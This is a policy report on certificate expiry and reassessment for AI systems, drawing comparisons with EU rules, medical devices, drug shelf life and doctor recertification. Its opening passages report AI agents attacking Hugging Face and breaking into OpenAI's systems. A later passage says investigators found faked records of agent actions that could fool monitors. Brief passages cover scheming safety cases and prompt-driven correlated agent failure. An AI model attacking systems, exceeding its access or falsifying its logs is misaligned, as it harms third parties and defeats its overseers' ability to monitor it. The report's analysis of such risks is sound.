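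The public's early understanding of the attack was also incomplete. An independent investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, not one or two as people first believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

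Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did that investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis runs to 91 pages and that OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. According to METR (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. They left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but they can't show that OpenAI's other models were free of the same behaviour or that its later safeguards worked.

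## Expiry and reassessment in AI rules and proposals

The EU's AI Act limits certificates to five years for AI systems under Annex I and four years for those under Annex III. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as the law on medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including biometrics, hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

These terms are maximums. Under Article 44 a certificate lasts for the period written on it, so a notified body could give a fast-changing system one year instead of four. The article provides no method for choosing that period. A drug company calculates an expiry date from measurements of decay, but Article 44 doesn't require a notified body to provide any evidence of how soon similar systems have failed.

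To get an extension, a provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must request one, and the notified body must reassess the system. Each extension can add up to four or five years, and the European Commission page gives no limit on the number of extensions. For biometric systems, the procedure covers the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Article 44 doesn't specify which tests the notified body must repeat, so an extension could rest on much less new evidence than the FDA gathered before it extended a drug's date.

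### Which systems need a certificate

The limits apply only to systems that an outside body certifies. For seven of the eight categories in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. No notified body takes part, so there is no certificate to expire. The provider signs a declaration that the system complies and must keep that declaration up to date.

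In the eighth category, biometrics, a provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards, and otherwise needs a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. European standards organisations are late with those standards. If the standards aren't finished when the rules take effect and the Commission hasn't issued substitutes, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a certificate from a notified body. Providers could switch to self-assessment once the standards are ready, so the number of certificates with an expiry date may then fall.

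The law for a regulated product sets the assessment procedure for the AI in it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a new clarification that a manufacturer doesn't have to hire an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's law lets manufacturers rely on standards instead, they still can, provided they have also applied standards covering the AI Act's requirements.

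The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven categories without a new Act. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### Reassessment before the certificate expires

If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The response must be proportionate, and the provider can appeal. The notified body must also report the decision to its national authority and to the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a provider to quietly take a rejected system to another assessor.

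Article 43 also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a tool for ranking job applications would need a new assessment if the provider adapted it to decide promotions too and hadn't planned for that use in the first assessment. This requirement covers many more systems than the expiry dates do, because it also applies to systems that providers assess themselves.

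Providers of AI systems that keep learning after release can describe the expected changes in advance. Those changes then don't count as substantial, so the provider doesn't need a new assessment after each routine update. The rule also gives providers a reason to describe the changes very broadly, and under self-assessment no outsider checks the description before the system goes on sale.

A substantial modification has to be a change to the system itself. A system can also become less safe because attackers improve or users find better ways to prompt it, as the evidence on how assessments age shows, but neither counts as a modification. Providers must monitor their systems after release, which may reveal such problems, but the Act sets no date by which a self-assessed system needs a new assessment.

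### Too early for evidence on renewals

Nobody knows yet how well these rules work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because delays in the standards and national assessment systems had made compliance harder than expected. It left Article 44 unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the Annex III duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

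A four-year certificate issued on the day the Annex III duties begin to apply would run until December 2031, and a five-year certificate issued on the day the Annex I duties begin to apply would run until August 2033. Regulators are therefore unlikely to learn much about renewals before the 2030s, though they may learn about suspensions and substantial modifications sooner.

The assessors aren't all in place either. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties begin.

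### Rules without certificates

The EU doesn't certify general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out many of the details, but developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the underlying duties.

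The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part of the code. Each developer that signs must write a safety framework and name the "trigger points" at which it will run quick tests of a model. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computing power during use or a new means of acting, such as a tool. The developer must also do a full risk assessment before release and again under certain conditions, though it needn't repeat any part that is still appropriate.

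Computing power during use can be a trigger, so the code can cover a change that the Act's definition of substantial modification may miss. A developer that gives an unchanged model a much larger budget for reasoning might have to test it again. But the developer chooses its own triggers, so this works only if it sets them low enough.

Serious incidents can also lead to a wider assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the reporting deadlines. A developer must report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks until it is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

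Under the AI Act, a certificate of compliance expires unless the provider renews it, but the Commission's designation of a model as posing systemic risk has no end date. The developer can ask for a review of the designation after six months but must give new and detailed reasons. In both cases, the company must supply the evidence to get the more favourable result.

| Rule | How long a finding lasts | What prompts an earlier reassessment | What follows a lapse or a failure |
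|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate under Annex III (biometrics) | Up to four years | A substantial modification, or a finding that the system no longer complies | The provider needs a reassessment to extend it; the assessor can suspend, withdraw or restrict it |
| EU certificate under Annex I (regulated products) | Up to five years | The same | The same |
| EU self-assessment | No end date | A substantial modification | There is no certificate to lose, but the provider remains responsible for compliance |
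| EU emergency authorisation, for reasons such as public security | A limited period while the full assessment goes on | An objection from a member state or the Commission within 15 days | The national authority withdraws it if the Commission finds it unjustified |
| EU code of practice | No certificate; the duties continue through the model's life | The developer's own trigger points, and serious incidents | The developer adds safeguards and assesses the risks again |
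| New York City's bias audit for hiring tools | One year | The yearly date applies whether or not the tool changes | The audit no longer serves as evidence of compliance |

### How long models stay in service

Four or five years is a long time compared with the working life of a recent AI model. Developers publish the dates on which they stop offering each model through their API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Many model names include a version date, so we can estimate how long those models lasted. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar list from OpenAI.

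| Model | Date in the name | End of API service | Approximate life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 30 |
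| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 (planned) | 17 |

Anthropic's list has 11 retired models with dates in their names. They lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 14. A product that started with a new model and replaced it every 14 months would use four models during a four-year certificate. New York's one-year term matches these lifespans much better.

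These are rough estimates. The date in a model's name isn't its release date, so most models were probably in service for slightly less time than estimated. The lists also leave out models that have no retirement date yet, some of which may last longer. A model's life also depends on where people use it. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available through the API, where it is due to shut down 11 months later.

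The lists cover general-purpose models, but the systems most likely to need an EU certificate are biometric tools and regulated products. A company that runs its own face-recognition model can keep using it for as long as it likes. The comparison matters most for products built on another company's model. These include products that use a version the customer has fine-tuned, since OpenAI shuts those versions down on the same schedule as the original.

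AI models can be retired for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives cost and complexity as the reasons for retiring old models. These models resemble the drug lots that the military withdrew before they failed. Retirement also makes it harder to find out how the models would have fared, because outside researchers lose access to them. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models and hopes to make them public again someday.

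A forced change of model in a certified product may count as a substantial modification, depending on what the provider planned for in its first assessment and whether the new model affects compliance. The provider may also be short of time. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI normally gives six months for its main ones. Brundage and colleagues expect even a basic audit to take a few weeks to a few months, so a provider with 60 days' notice could lose the old model before an assessor has approved the new one.

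### The case for fixed terms

A fixed term is easy to check, works even if nobody reports a change, and gives companies a known date to plan for. For similar reasons, the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted regular reviews of the code itself, perhaps every two years.

It is hard to choose how long a certificate should last, because a long term can leave a false certificate in force for years, while a short one makes companies pay for assessments that produce no new findings. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit of an advanced AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. Over four years, yearly audits would cost four times as much as a single audit, or $1.2 million to $2.4 million. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a small company might not be able to.

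Supporters of fixed terms can reply that the date is only a backstop. The AI Act also uses event triggers and suspensions, so an assessor needn't wait four years to act on a known problem. Later assessments may also be cheaper than the first if the assessor can reuse earlier work. This is a good defence of having an expiry date, but it doesn't show that four or five years is the right term.

Renewals can also weaken an auditor's independence. In most proposals the company chooses and pays its auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may suspect that the next contract does, and each expiry date gives the company a chance to switch to a more lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to discourage this, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine.

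### The case for event triggers

When events rather than fixed dates trigger reassessment, assessors review new models at release and existing systems when they change. The owner of an unchanged system doesn't have to pay for a repeat review. This design fits the view that fixed expiry dates on medicines waste good drugs.

It is unsettled which changes should trigger a new assessment, and the question is especially hard for AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems change far more often than most regulated products and that their behaviour can shift gradually. Ten small updates might each fall below the threshold for a new assessment but together produce a very different system. One remedy is to compare each version with the last assessed version instead of the one just before it.

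That wouldn't help with attackers or users who become more skilful while the system stays the same. A regulator could require a new assessment after such developments, for example after a serious attack on a similar system. But then someone has to watch for them, which is close to continuous monitoring.

Triggers don't necessarily save money either. Anthropic listed 16 active models in early December 2026. If each needed its own basic audit, the total would be $4.8 million to $9.6 million. Auditors could probably share work between similar models, but a rule based on releases may still require more assessments than a yearly date would if a developer releases models often.

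### Continuous assurance and its four levels

The live certification that Brundage and colleagues propose works only if an auditor quickly notices when something the certificate assumes, such as the model version or the safety settings, has changed. That depends on how much the auditor can see, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving more confidence than the one before.

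| Level | Length of the audit | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | The system's answers, some documents and a few staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of logs and training data, internal safety documents, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
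| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, processes and decisions, with automated monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

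An AAL-1 audit is close to a snapshot. In the paper's example, auditors test a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such conclusions have "a short half-life" and depend heavily on what the company tells the auditor.

At AAL-2, the auditor also checks that the model it tested is the one customers use, which would reveal whether the company had secretly replaced it. Certificates lose their status automatically after an important change only at AAL-3. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, so even if companies followed this advice, most certificates would still age between audits.

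Assessments at the higher levels are expensive, and nobody could carry them out when the paper was published. The expected dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon, and the cost estimates are very uncertain. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from such a regime. Someone without that interest should check the proposal's costs and benefits, though the interest is no reason to reject it.

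Continuous monitoring also depends on reliable records. Depp's September 2026 essay *Certified Uncertain* recounts that the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found successfully faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. An automated monitor that trusted those records could have reported that a certificate's assumptions still held when they didn't. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, but they expect this only at AAL-4.

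### The case against government certificates

In an essay published by the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group in Washington, Jeffrey Depp opposes government certificates for AI systems, however long they remain valid. Depp accepts that testing is necessary but objects to making a test result a condition for selling or releasing a system.

Depp first argues that although tests can find faults, no finite number of them can prove that a system will behave acceptably with every user, tool and future update. Depp's main example is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which used about $400,000 of donated computing credits and whose answers were still preliminary. The investigators couldn't examine the main model directly, and they had so much material that they relied on other AI agents to analyse it, and those agents sometimes made mistakes.

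Depp then draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among many people and emerges only as they act. A laboratory can't foresee every way in which a hospital, a bank or a criminal will use a model. Companies also discover better safety methods by competing and experimenting, so a regulator that fixes the requirements for a certificate may keep them using old ones.

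The essay argues on political grounds that certificates favour large companies. A big developer can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of dollars in revenue, while a startup can't. Established firms may therefore support a certificate because it keeps competitors out. People may also treat a certificate as a government guarantee. In American law, federal approval can block some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court barred certain claims about the design and labelling of a medical device because the FDA had approved it.

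An expiry date answers part of this criticism. A certificate that covers a stated version for a stated period doesn't promise that the system will always be safe, and the date shows readers that the finding will become less reliable over time. But expiry makes the cost problem worse, because a small company has to pay again at each renewal. If both of Depp's arguments are right, changing the term can't solve both problems, since a shorter term costs companies more and a longer one makes the certificate less reliable.

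Depp proposes replacing certificates with "assurance cases", in which the developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use under particular conditions. Customers, insurers and independent auditors can challenge the argument. The developer would repeat its tests after important changes, release the system in stages and monitor it in use. Government could demand such evidence for systems it buys and would enforce the ordinary law on fraud, negligence and injury, but it wouldn't decide which general-purpose models may go on sale.

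Depp takes the underlying idea from drug manufacturing. The FDA holds that a company can't create quality by testing finished products, but has to build it into the process and keep checking that process after sales begin. Depp would borrow this practice but not the agency's power to approve or refuse a product, which the essay calls expensive, slow and centralised.

In a discussion that Depp quotes, the law professor Kevin Frazier argues the other side: testing is difficult and takes a lot of resources, but it builds confidence and so encourages people to adopt AI. Depp agrees that this can be true and wants competing private assessors to provide that confidence.

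Private assessment works best for customers who can bargain. A bank can refuse to buy a system until the developer lets an auditor inspect it. People who never bought the system have no such leverage. Hugging Face, for example, was not taking part in the test that led to the attack on it. Depp would let injured parties go to court, which may compensate them afterwards and encourage developers to be careful. But Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can't judge a developer's safety claims from public information alone, because many important details are confidential. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw such details only because OpenAI invited them in, and under a voluntary system a developer with more to hide could refuse.

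## What other certification schemes show about expiry

No company has yet had to renew a certificate under the EU's AI Act, so evidence on how expiry works in practice has to come from older schemes. The most useful comparisons are with schemes in which only some certificates expire, or in which regulators want to change how long certificates last.

### The five-year limit on medical devices

EU certificates for medical devices last at most five years, the same limit the AI Act sets for AI in regulated products. Re-certification then requires a notified body to audit the manufacturer's quality management and review technical documents for its devices. The European Commission staff paper *Cost-savings* (2025) puts the cost of the audit at about €20,000 for a very small manufacturer and €100,000 for a very large one.

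On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the limit. A certificate would stay valid as long as the manufacturer complied with the rules, and periodic reviews would replace re-certification. In these reviews, the notified body would look at changes to the device, evidence from its use and whether the device still matched the state of the art. According to a UK government summary, the notified body could still set an end date if it had justified grounds.

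The proposal isn't law yet, so the limit still applies. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records broad support among governments, though several were wary of the combined effect of the many simplifications. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Governments agreed on a common position in December 2026. In TÜV-Verband's press release *Medizinprodukte*, Germany's testing companies welcomed the progress but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave gaps in safety.

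### When too many certificates run out at once

The EU tightened its device rules in 2017, and manufacturers needed new certificates for many products already on sale. Notified bodies, which issue the certificates, couldn't keep up. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for medium-risk devices. The Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage* explains that patients might otherwise have lost access to devices that nobody could certify in time. Lawmakers also twice postponed the deadlines for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.

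Many products needed an outside assessment for the first time, so this wasn't a test of routine renewal. About 80% of in vitro diagnostics have never had one, according to Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), a response to the Commission from the association of notified bodies. But the delays do show what can happen when there are too few assessors to meet a deadline. If lawmakers enforce the deadline, useful products leave the market whether or not they are safe. If lawmakers postpone it, as the EU repeatedly did, products stay on sale without the new assessment.

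Routine renewals can cause smaller backlogs. The Commission's staff say that work piles up at renewal time and takes assessors away from new products. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, calls the five-year cycle an artificial bottleneck.

The same could happen with AI certificates. If notified bodies issue many of them when the AI Act's duties begin, and give each the longest possible term, most will expire at about the same time. Notified bodies could avoid this by varying how long the first certificates last.

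### What renewal adds to the other checks

Expiry is only one of several checks on a medical device, and the Commission would relax most of the others at the same time:

| Check | Current rule | Proposed rule | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of the certificate | At least every five years | Periodic review, usually with no end date | €227 million |
| Audit of the manufacturer | Every year | Every two years for manufacturers with a good record | €63.5 million |
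| Review of technical documents after certification | A sample every year | Only when there is a specific concern | €1.1 billion |
| Unannounced audit | At least once in five years | Only when there is a specific concern | €62.7 million |
| Approval of major changes | One at a time | Some agreed in advance as part of a plan | €477.6 million |

These estimates leave out the manufacturers' own staff costs. Team-NB cites an industry survey in which notified bodies' fees made up less than 7% of manufacturers' regulatory costs and staff nearly 90%, so the real savings could be much larger. Estimates of the cost of AI audits may also be too low if they include only the auditor's bill.

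The Commission argues that re-certification duplicates regular surveillance, but its proposal would also cut back that surveillance. Dropping the yearly samples would save nearly five times as much as dropping re-certification. Open-ended certificates depend more on the remaining checks, so the case for them is weaker if regulators reduce those checks too.

The Commission's calculations suggest that re-certification is more than a formality. Not reissuing the certificate would save only about 10%. The other savings come from sampling fewer documents and reviewing individual products in less depth, at about 60% of the present level. If notified bodies had been approving renewals with little scrutiny, there would be little depth to cut, though even a thorough review can find nothing wrong.

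Team-NB says that re-certification doesn't repeat the original assessment. The assessor checks whether the manufacturer has kept the device up to date with current standards, and whether small design changes have added up to a product that the original evidence no longer covers. Reports from hospitals may not reveal either problem. For example, a device's cybersecurity may fall behind current standards long before anybody breaks into it, so hospitals would have no incident to report. The same argument supports periodic checks on AI systems.

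Notified bodies earn fees from re-certification, and Team-NB lists the loss of fee-earning work among its objections. Manufacturers have the opposite interest, and BVMed, a German industry association, argues that full re-certification has taken up a lot of staff time and money without a matching gain in safety.

The best evidence would be the share of renewals in which the assessor refused a certificate or made the manufacturer fix something, which could be compared with the 12% of drug lots whose dates the FDA refused to extend. The Commission's staff paper estimates what renewals cost, but not how often assessors find a fault. The Commission also decided against a full impact assessment, reasoning that the law's main features would stay the same.

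### Compromises between a fixed term and no term

*Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes keeping the five-year limit for a device's first certificate. If the device passed its reassessment, the next certificate could be open-ended. The FDA's results are a reason for caution about guaranteeing only one reassessment, because 18% of the drug lots that passed their first retest failed a later one.

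Team-NB would instead keep regular reviews and relax other checks for manufacturers that pass two reviews in a row, over about six years, without serious problems. It wants closer scrutiny again when a product gets old. In its members' experience, faults tend to appear soon after a device goes on sale and again as it becomes obsolete. Recalls of AI medical devices fit the early part of this pattern.

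Even supporters of the Commission's plan want periodic reviews defined more clearly. BVMed complains that the proposal doesn't specify precisely enough what a review must cover, how thorough it should be or how often it should happen. BEUC wants the Commission to set the frequency and procedure in a binding act. Otherwise a busy notified body could put off a review, whereas a manufacturer can't ignore its certificate's expiry.

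The proposal would also remove medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. BEUC objects that lawmakers had just rejected that idea when they negotiated the 2026 amendments to the Act. If they reject it again but still abolish the five-year limit on medical device certificates, the EU will have dropped that limit for devices while keeping it in the AI Act.

### American doctors with and without an expiry date

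The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies internists, doctors who specialise in general medical care for adults. It stopped issuing lifelong certificates in 1990. Internists certified after that had to renew every ten years, while those certified earlier could keep their permanent certificates. Because the rule divided doctors by certification date rather than ability, it gave researchers an unusually good chance to study the effect of expiry.

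*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared internists first certified in 1991, who had to complete the renewal programme in 2001, with internists certified in 1989, who did not have to. It tracked both groups' patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, before the renewals (1999–2000) and afterwards (2002–2005). The outcomes measured were hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented and the total cost of care.

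| | Doctors who had to renew | Doctors with permanent certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 956 | 974 |
| Number of patients | 84,215 | 69,830 |
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, before | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, after | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Yearly cost per patient, before | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Yearly cost per patient, after | $7,633 | $7,793 |

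Admissions rose in both groups, probably in part because the patients were getting older. The estimated effect of the renewal requirement was 0.1 extra admissions per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Renewal is therefore unlikely to have prevented more than about 3% of these admissions.

Costs did rise slightly less among the doctors who had to renew, by $167 per patient a year (plausible range about $64 to $271), or 2.5% of the average cost. With roughly 88 patients per doctor in the study, that comes to about $14,700 a year for each doctor, so even a small effect could be worth paying for. But the study doesn't show why costs grew more slowly or whether patients were better off. According to the study's author information, some of the researchers worked for the board, which had an interest in finding a benefit.

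The two groups had qualified only two years apart, so differences in age and training were probably small. The comparison could still have missed some benefits. Doctors certified in 1991 knew from the start that they would have to renew, so they may have kept up their studies throughout the 1990s, and any improvement would then have shown up before 2001. The two groups' similar admission rates in 1999 and 2000 show little sign of this. Doctors with permanent certificates could also renew voluntarily, which would make the groups more alike.

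Hayes, Jackson and colleagues' *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, in the same issue of the medical journal *JAMA*, compared 71 internists who had to renew their certification with 34 who didn't. Each worked at one of four medical centres for military veterans. Across 68,213 patients, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of routine care, which included cancer screening and blood pressure control.

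This is weaker evidence than the Medicare study. With so few doctors, the researchers could have missed fairly large differences on some measures. For example, the odds that a patient took aspirin after a heart attack could plausibly have differed by 40% in either direction. The doctors with permanent certificates also belonged to an older generation. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but the type of certificate depended on the year a doctor qualified, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time since certification.

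A later study, *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, compared doctors who had renewed their certificates with those who had let them lapse. It covered 1,260 internists first certified in 1991 and used their certification status 20 years later. Hui and Shroff (2018) report in *ABIM research suggests that doctors who maintain board certification provide better patient* that most had kept their certification, and that those who had did better on standard measures of care.

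That doesn't show that renewal made them better doctors, because conscientious doctors may be more likely to renew. But a lapsed certificate can be informative even if renewal improves nobody. Similarly, an AI developer that declines to renew a certificate may have less confidence in its system than one that renews, though it may also just want to save money.

By 2014 the board required doctors to complete an assessment every two years as well as a high-stakes exam every ten. *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017) reports that internists revolted against the new and costly requirement. The Medicare study suggests that even a demanding renewal can have little effect on patients' health. A regulator should have some evidence that a renewal test measures something that affects safety before imposing a similar burden on AI developers.

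However, the results don't show that AI certificates can safely do without renewal. A doctor's knowledge goes out of date gradually, and doctors can keep learning between exams, whereas an AI provider can replace the model in a certified product overnight.

### Hardware certificates that never expire

PSA Certified, a security scheme for computer hardware and the software built into it, puts no expiry dates on its certificates. Each certificate gives the evaluation date and the hardware and software versions covered. PSA Certified's *Certificate Validity* warns that confidence in a certificate "will diminish" over time and leaves readers to judge how much that matters.

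The scheme does recommend that holders consider renewing every year, and that the testing laboratories contact them around the second anniversary to find out whether renewal is necessary. A developer that changes the design should work out whether the change could affect security and, if so, review whether it needs a new certificate. A newly discovered vulnerability that is likely to affect security calls for an urgent review, and the developer should tell the scheme if the certificate is no longer valid.

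These recommendations combine yearly renewal with event triggers, but a developer that skips the yearly renewal keeps its certificate. The developer also judges whether a design change or vulnerability matters, even though it has the most to lose by saying yes. A renewed certificate normally keeps the old reference number with one digit increased, so a buyer has to look closely to tell the two apart.

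Leaving the judgement to readers works best when they are experts. A company that buys chips in large numbers can check for newly published attacks and demand a fresh evaluation. Someone who buys a product containing one of those chips may never see the certificate. Similarly, a bank's security team could interpret a two-year-old audit of a chatbot, but most of the bank's customers couldn't.

PSA Certified's warning applies even to a product that hasn't changed. A specific version of a chip and its software is about as fixed as a sealed tablet, yet its certificate becomes less reliable as people discover new vulnerabilities. The same is true of a certificate that names the exact version of an AI model.

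The scheme has no comparison group with expiring certificates, and its guidance doesn't give how many holders renew. If most holders renewed within two years, that would be some evidence that advice can work without a deadline. If few did, buyers would be relying on old evaluations unless they checked the dates.

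## Whether the drug evidence carries over to AI certificates

Anyone who wants to argue from the FDA's retests to longer AI certificates needs four steps:

1. Manufacturers set drug expiry dates cautiously.
2. Most drugs outlast their dates.
3. Regulators set the terms of AI certificates in a similar way.
4. AI certificates therefore probably expire too soon.

The two claims about drugs are mostly true. The comparison with AI certificates is weak, and the conclusion would need more support even if the comparison held.

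### Testing the argument

Drug dates are cautious because of the rules for calculating them. The date has to suit the worst lot tested, and a company with two years of data can rarely claim a shelf life of more than three. Lyon and colleagues provide good evidence that most lots outlast such dates, at least among the drugs that the military chose and stored well. Fragile drugs and drugs kept in bathroom cabinets are exceptions, but the argument depends only on most lots outlasting their dates.

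The first problem is the claim that regulators set AI terms in a similar way. The European Commission page on Article 44 gives no calculation for the EU's limits of five and four years. Five years is also the EU's limit for medical devices, so lawmakers may have copied it. The FDA's results show that one method produces short dates, but a limit chosen without that method could just as easily be too long.

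Google DeepMind leaves a margin closer to a drug company's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that its models can't yet scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while deceiving their overseers. The company sets an alert threshold below each level of ability it considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay under the critical level.

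That gap works like a stability margin only if the company knows how fast its models' abilities grow. The reviewers recommend asking for a justification of how long the argument stays valid. Drug companies don't try to make their tablets decay faster, but the reviewers point out that the AI developer is working to add many of the abilities that would undermine the argument.

Brecker and colleagues conclude from their interviews that assessors should set each certificate's term according to how quickly the AI system's data and surroundings change, rather than use a fixed period, such as three years, for every system. Few regulators have the evidence to set terms this way, because hardly anyone has repeated the same audit after a long gap.

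Facchini ran a test of bias in September 2025 and returned to it a year later. Models from four companies decided whether to invest in a startup and how much, based on a pitch that stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. By the second test, developers had shut down two of the models, and a hosting service had withdrawn a third model from the type of access used in the audit. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size, even though the prompts were identical and the model's name referred to a fixed, dated version.

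Facchini can't tell what caused the change, and the first round didn't record which model had replied. One model on one task also isn't enough to establish a failure rate. A different result isn't necessarily a failure, since GPT-4.1's bias shrank and the model would still have met a certificate that set a maximum for it. But a year-old audit no longer accurately described any of the four models as customers could then use them, so there is little reason here to assume that AI certificates stay accurate after they expire.

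Even if regulators had set certificate terms as cautiously as drug companies set expiry dates, the certificates wouldn't necessarily expire too soon. A term is too short only if the extra tests it requires cost more than the harm they prevent, and the drug results don't measure either amount for AI.

### Where AI certificates differ from drugs

A drug usually loses strength at a rate that a laboratory can measure. If a lot had 99% of its active ingredient last year and has 98% now, a chemist can estimate when it will reach 90%. The FDA relied on such trends when it extended a lot's expiry date by a year. An AI system that has passed two audits may be no less likely to fail soon than one that has passed once, because earlier scores don't predict a new method of attack or a sudden change in customers' habits. A pass is therefore good evidence about the day of the test but much weaker evidence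 about the following year. Where accuracy drifts slowly, an assessor can plot it and estimate when it will fall too low, as a chemist does with a drug's strength.

A drug's durability also depends on how it is stored. The FDA tested drugs in sealed containers from monitored warehouses, whereas an AI system in use is more exposed, like nitroglycerin tablets carried in a pocket. A company can run its own copy of a model to prevent the provider from changing it, but new users, data and attackers can still reach the system.

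Every copy of an AI model also has the same faults, whereas when the FDA rejected one lot of atropine, holders of other lots could go on using theirs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises a formal argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that if many institutions use one model, their errors coincide perfectly, so having several decision-makers no longer protects anybody. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a single malicious prompt can make every agent built on one model fail together. The agents' agreement may then look like confirmation that they are right.

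Buying from several companies may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than those of two weaker models from the same company. The study's markets were simpler than real ones, and nobody knows yet whether the pattern holds in other fields.

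*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that relying on one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. It warns against settling the question by "a quick analogy with agriculture", where a single disease can destroy a whole crop. That debate is mostly about fair treatment, and less about simultaneous breakdowns, but the warning also applies to analogies with pills. Shared faults also have an advantage, because one good test can cover every copy.

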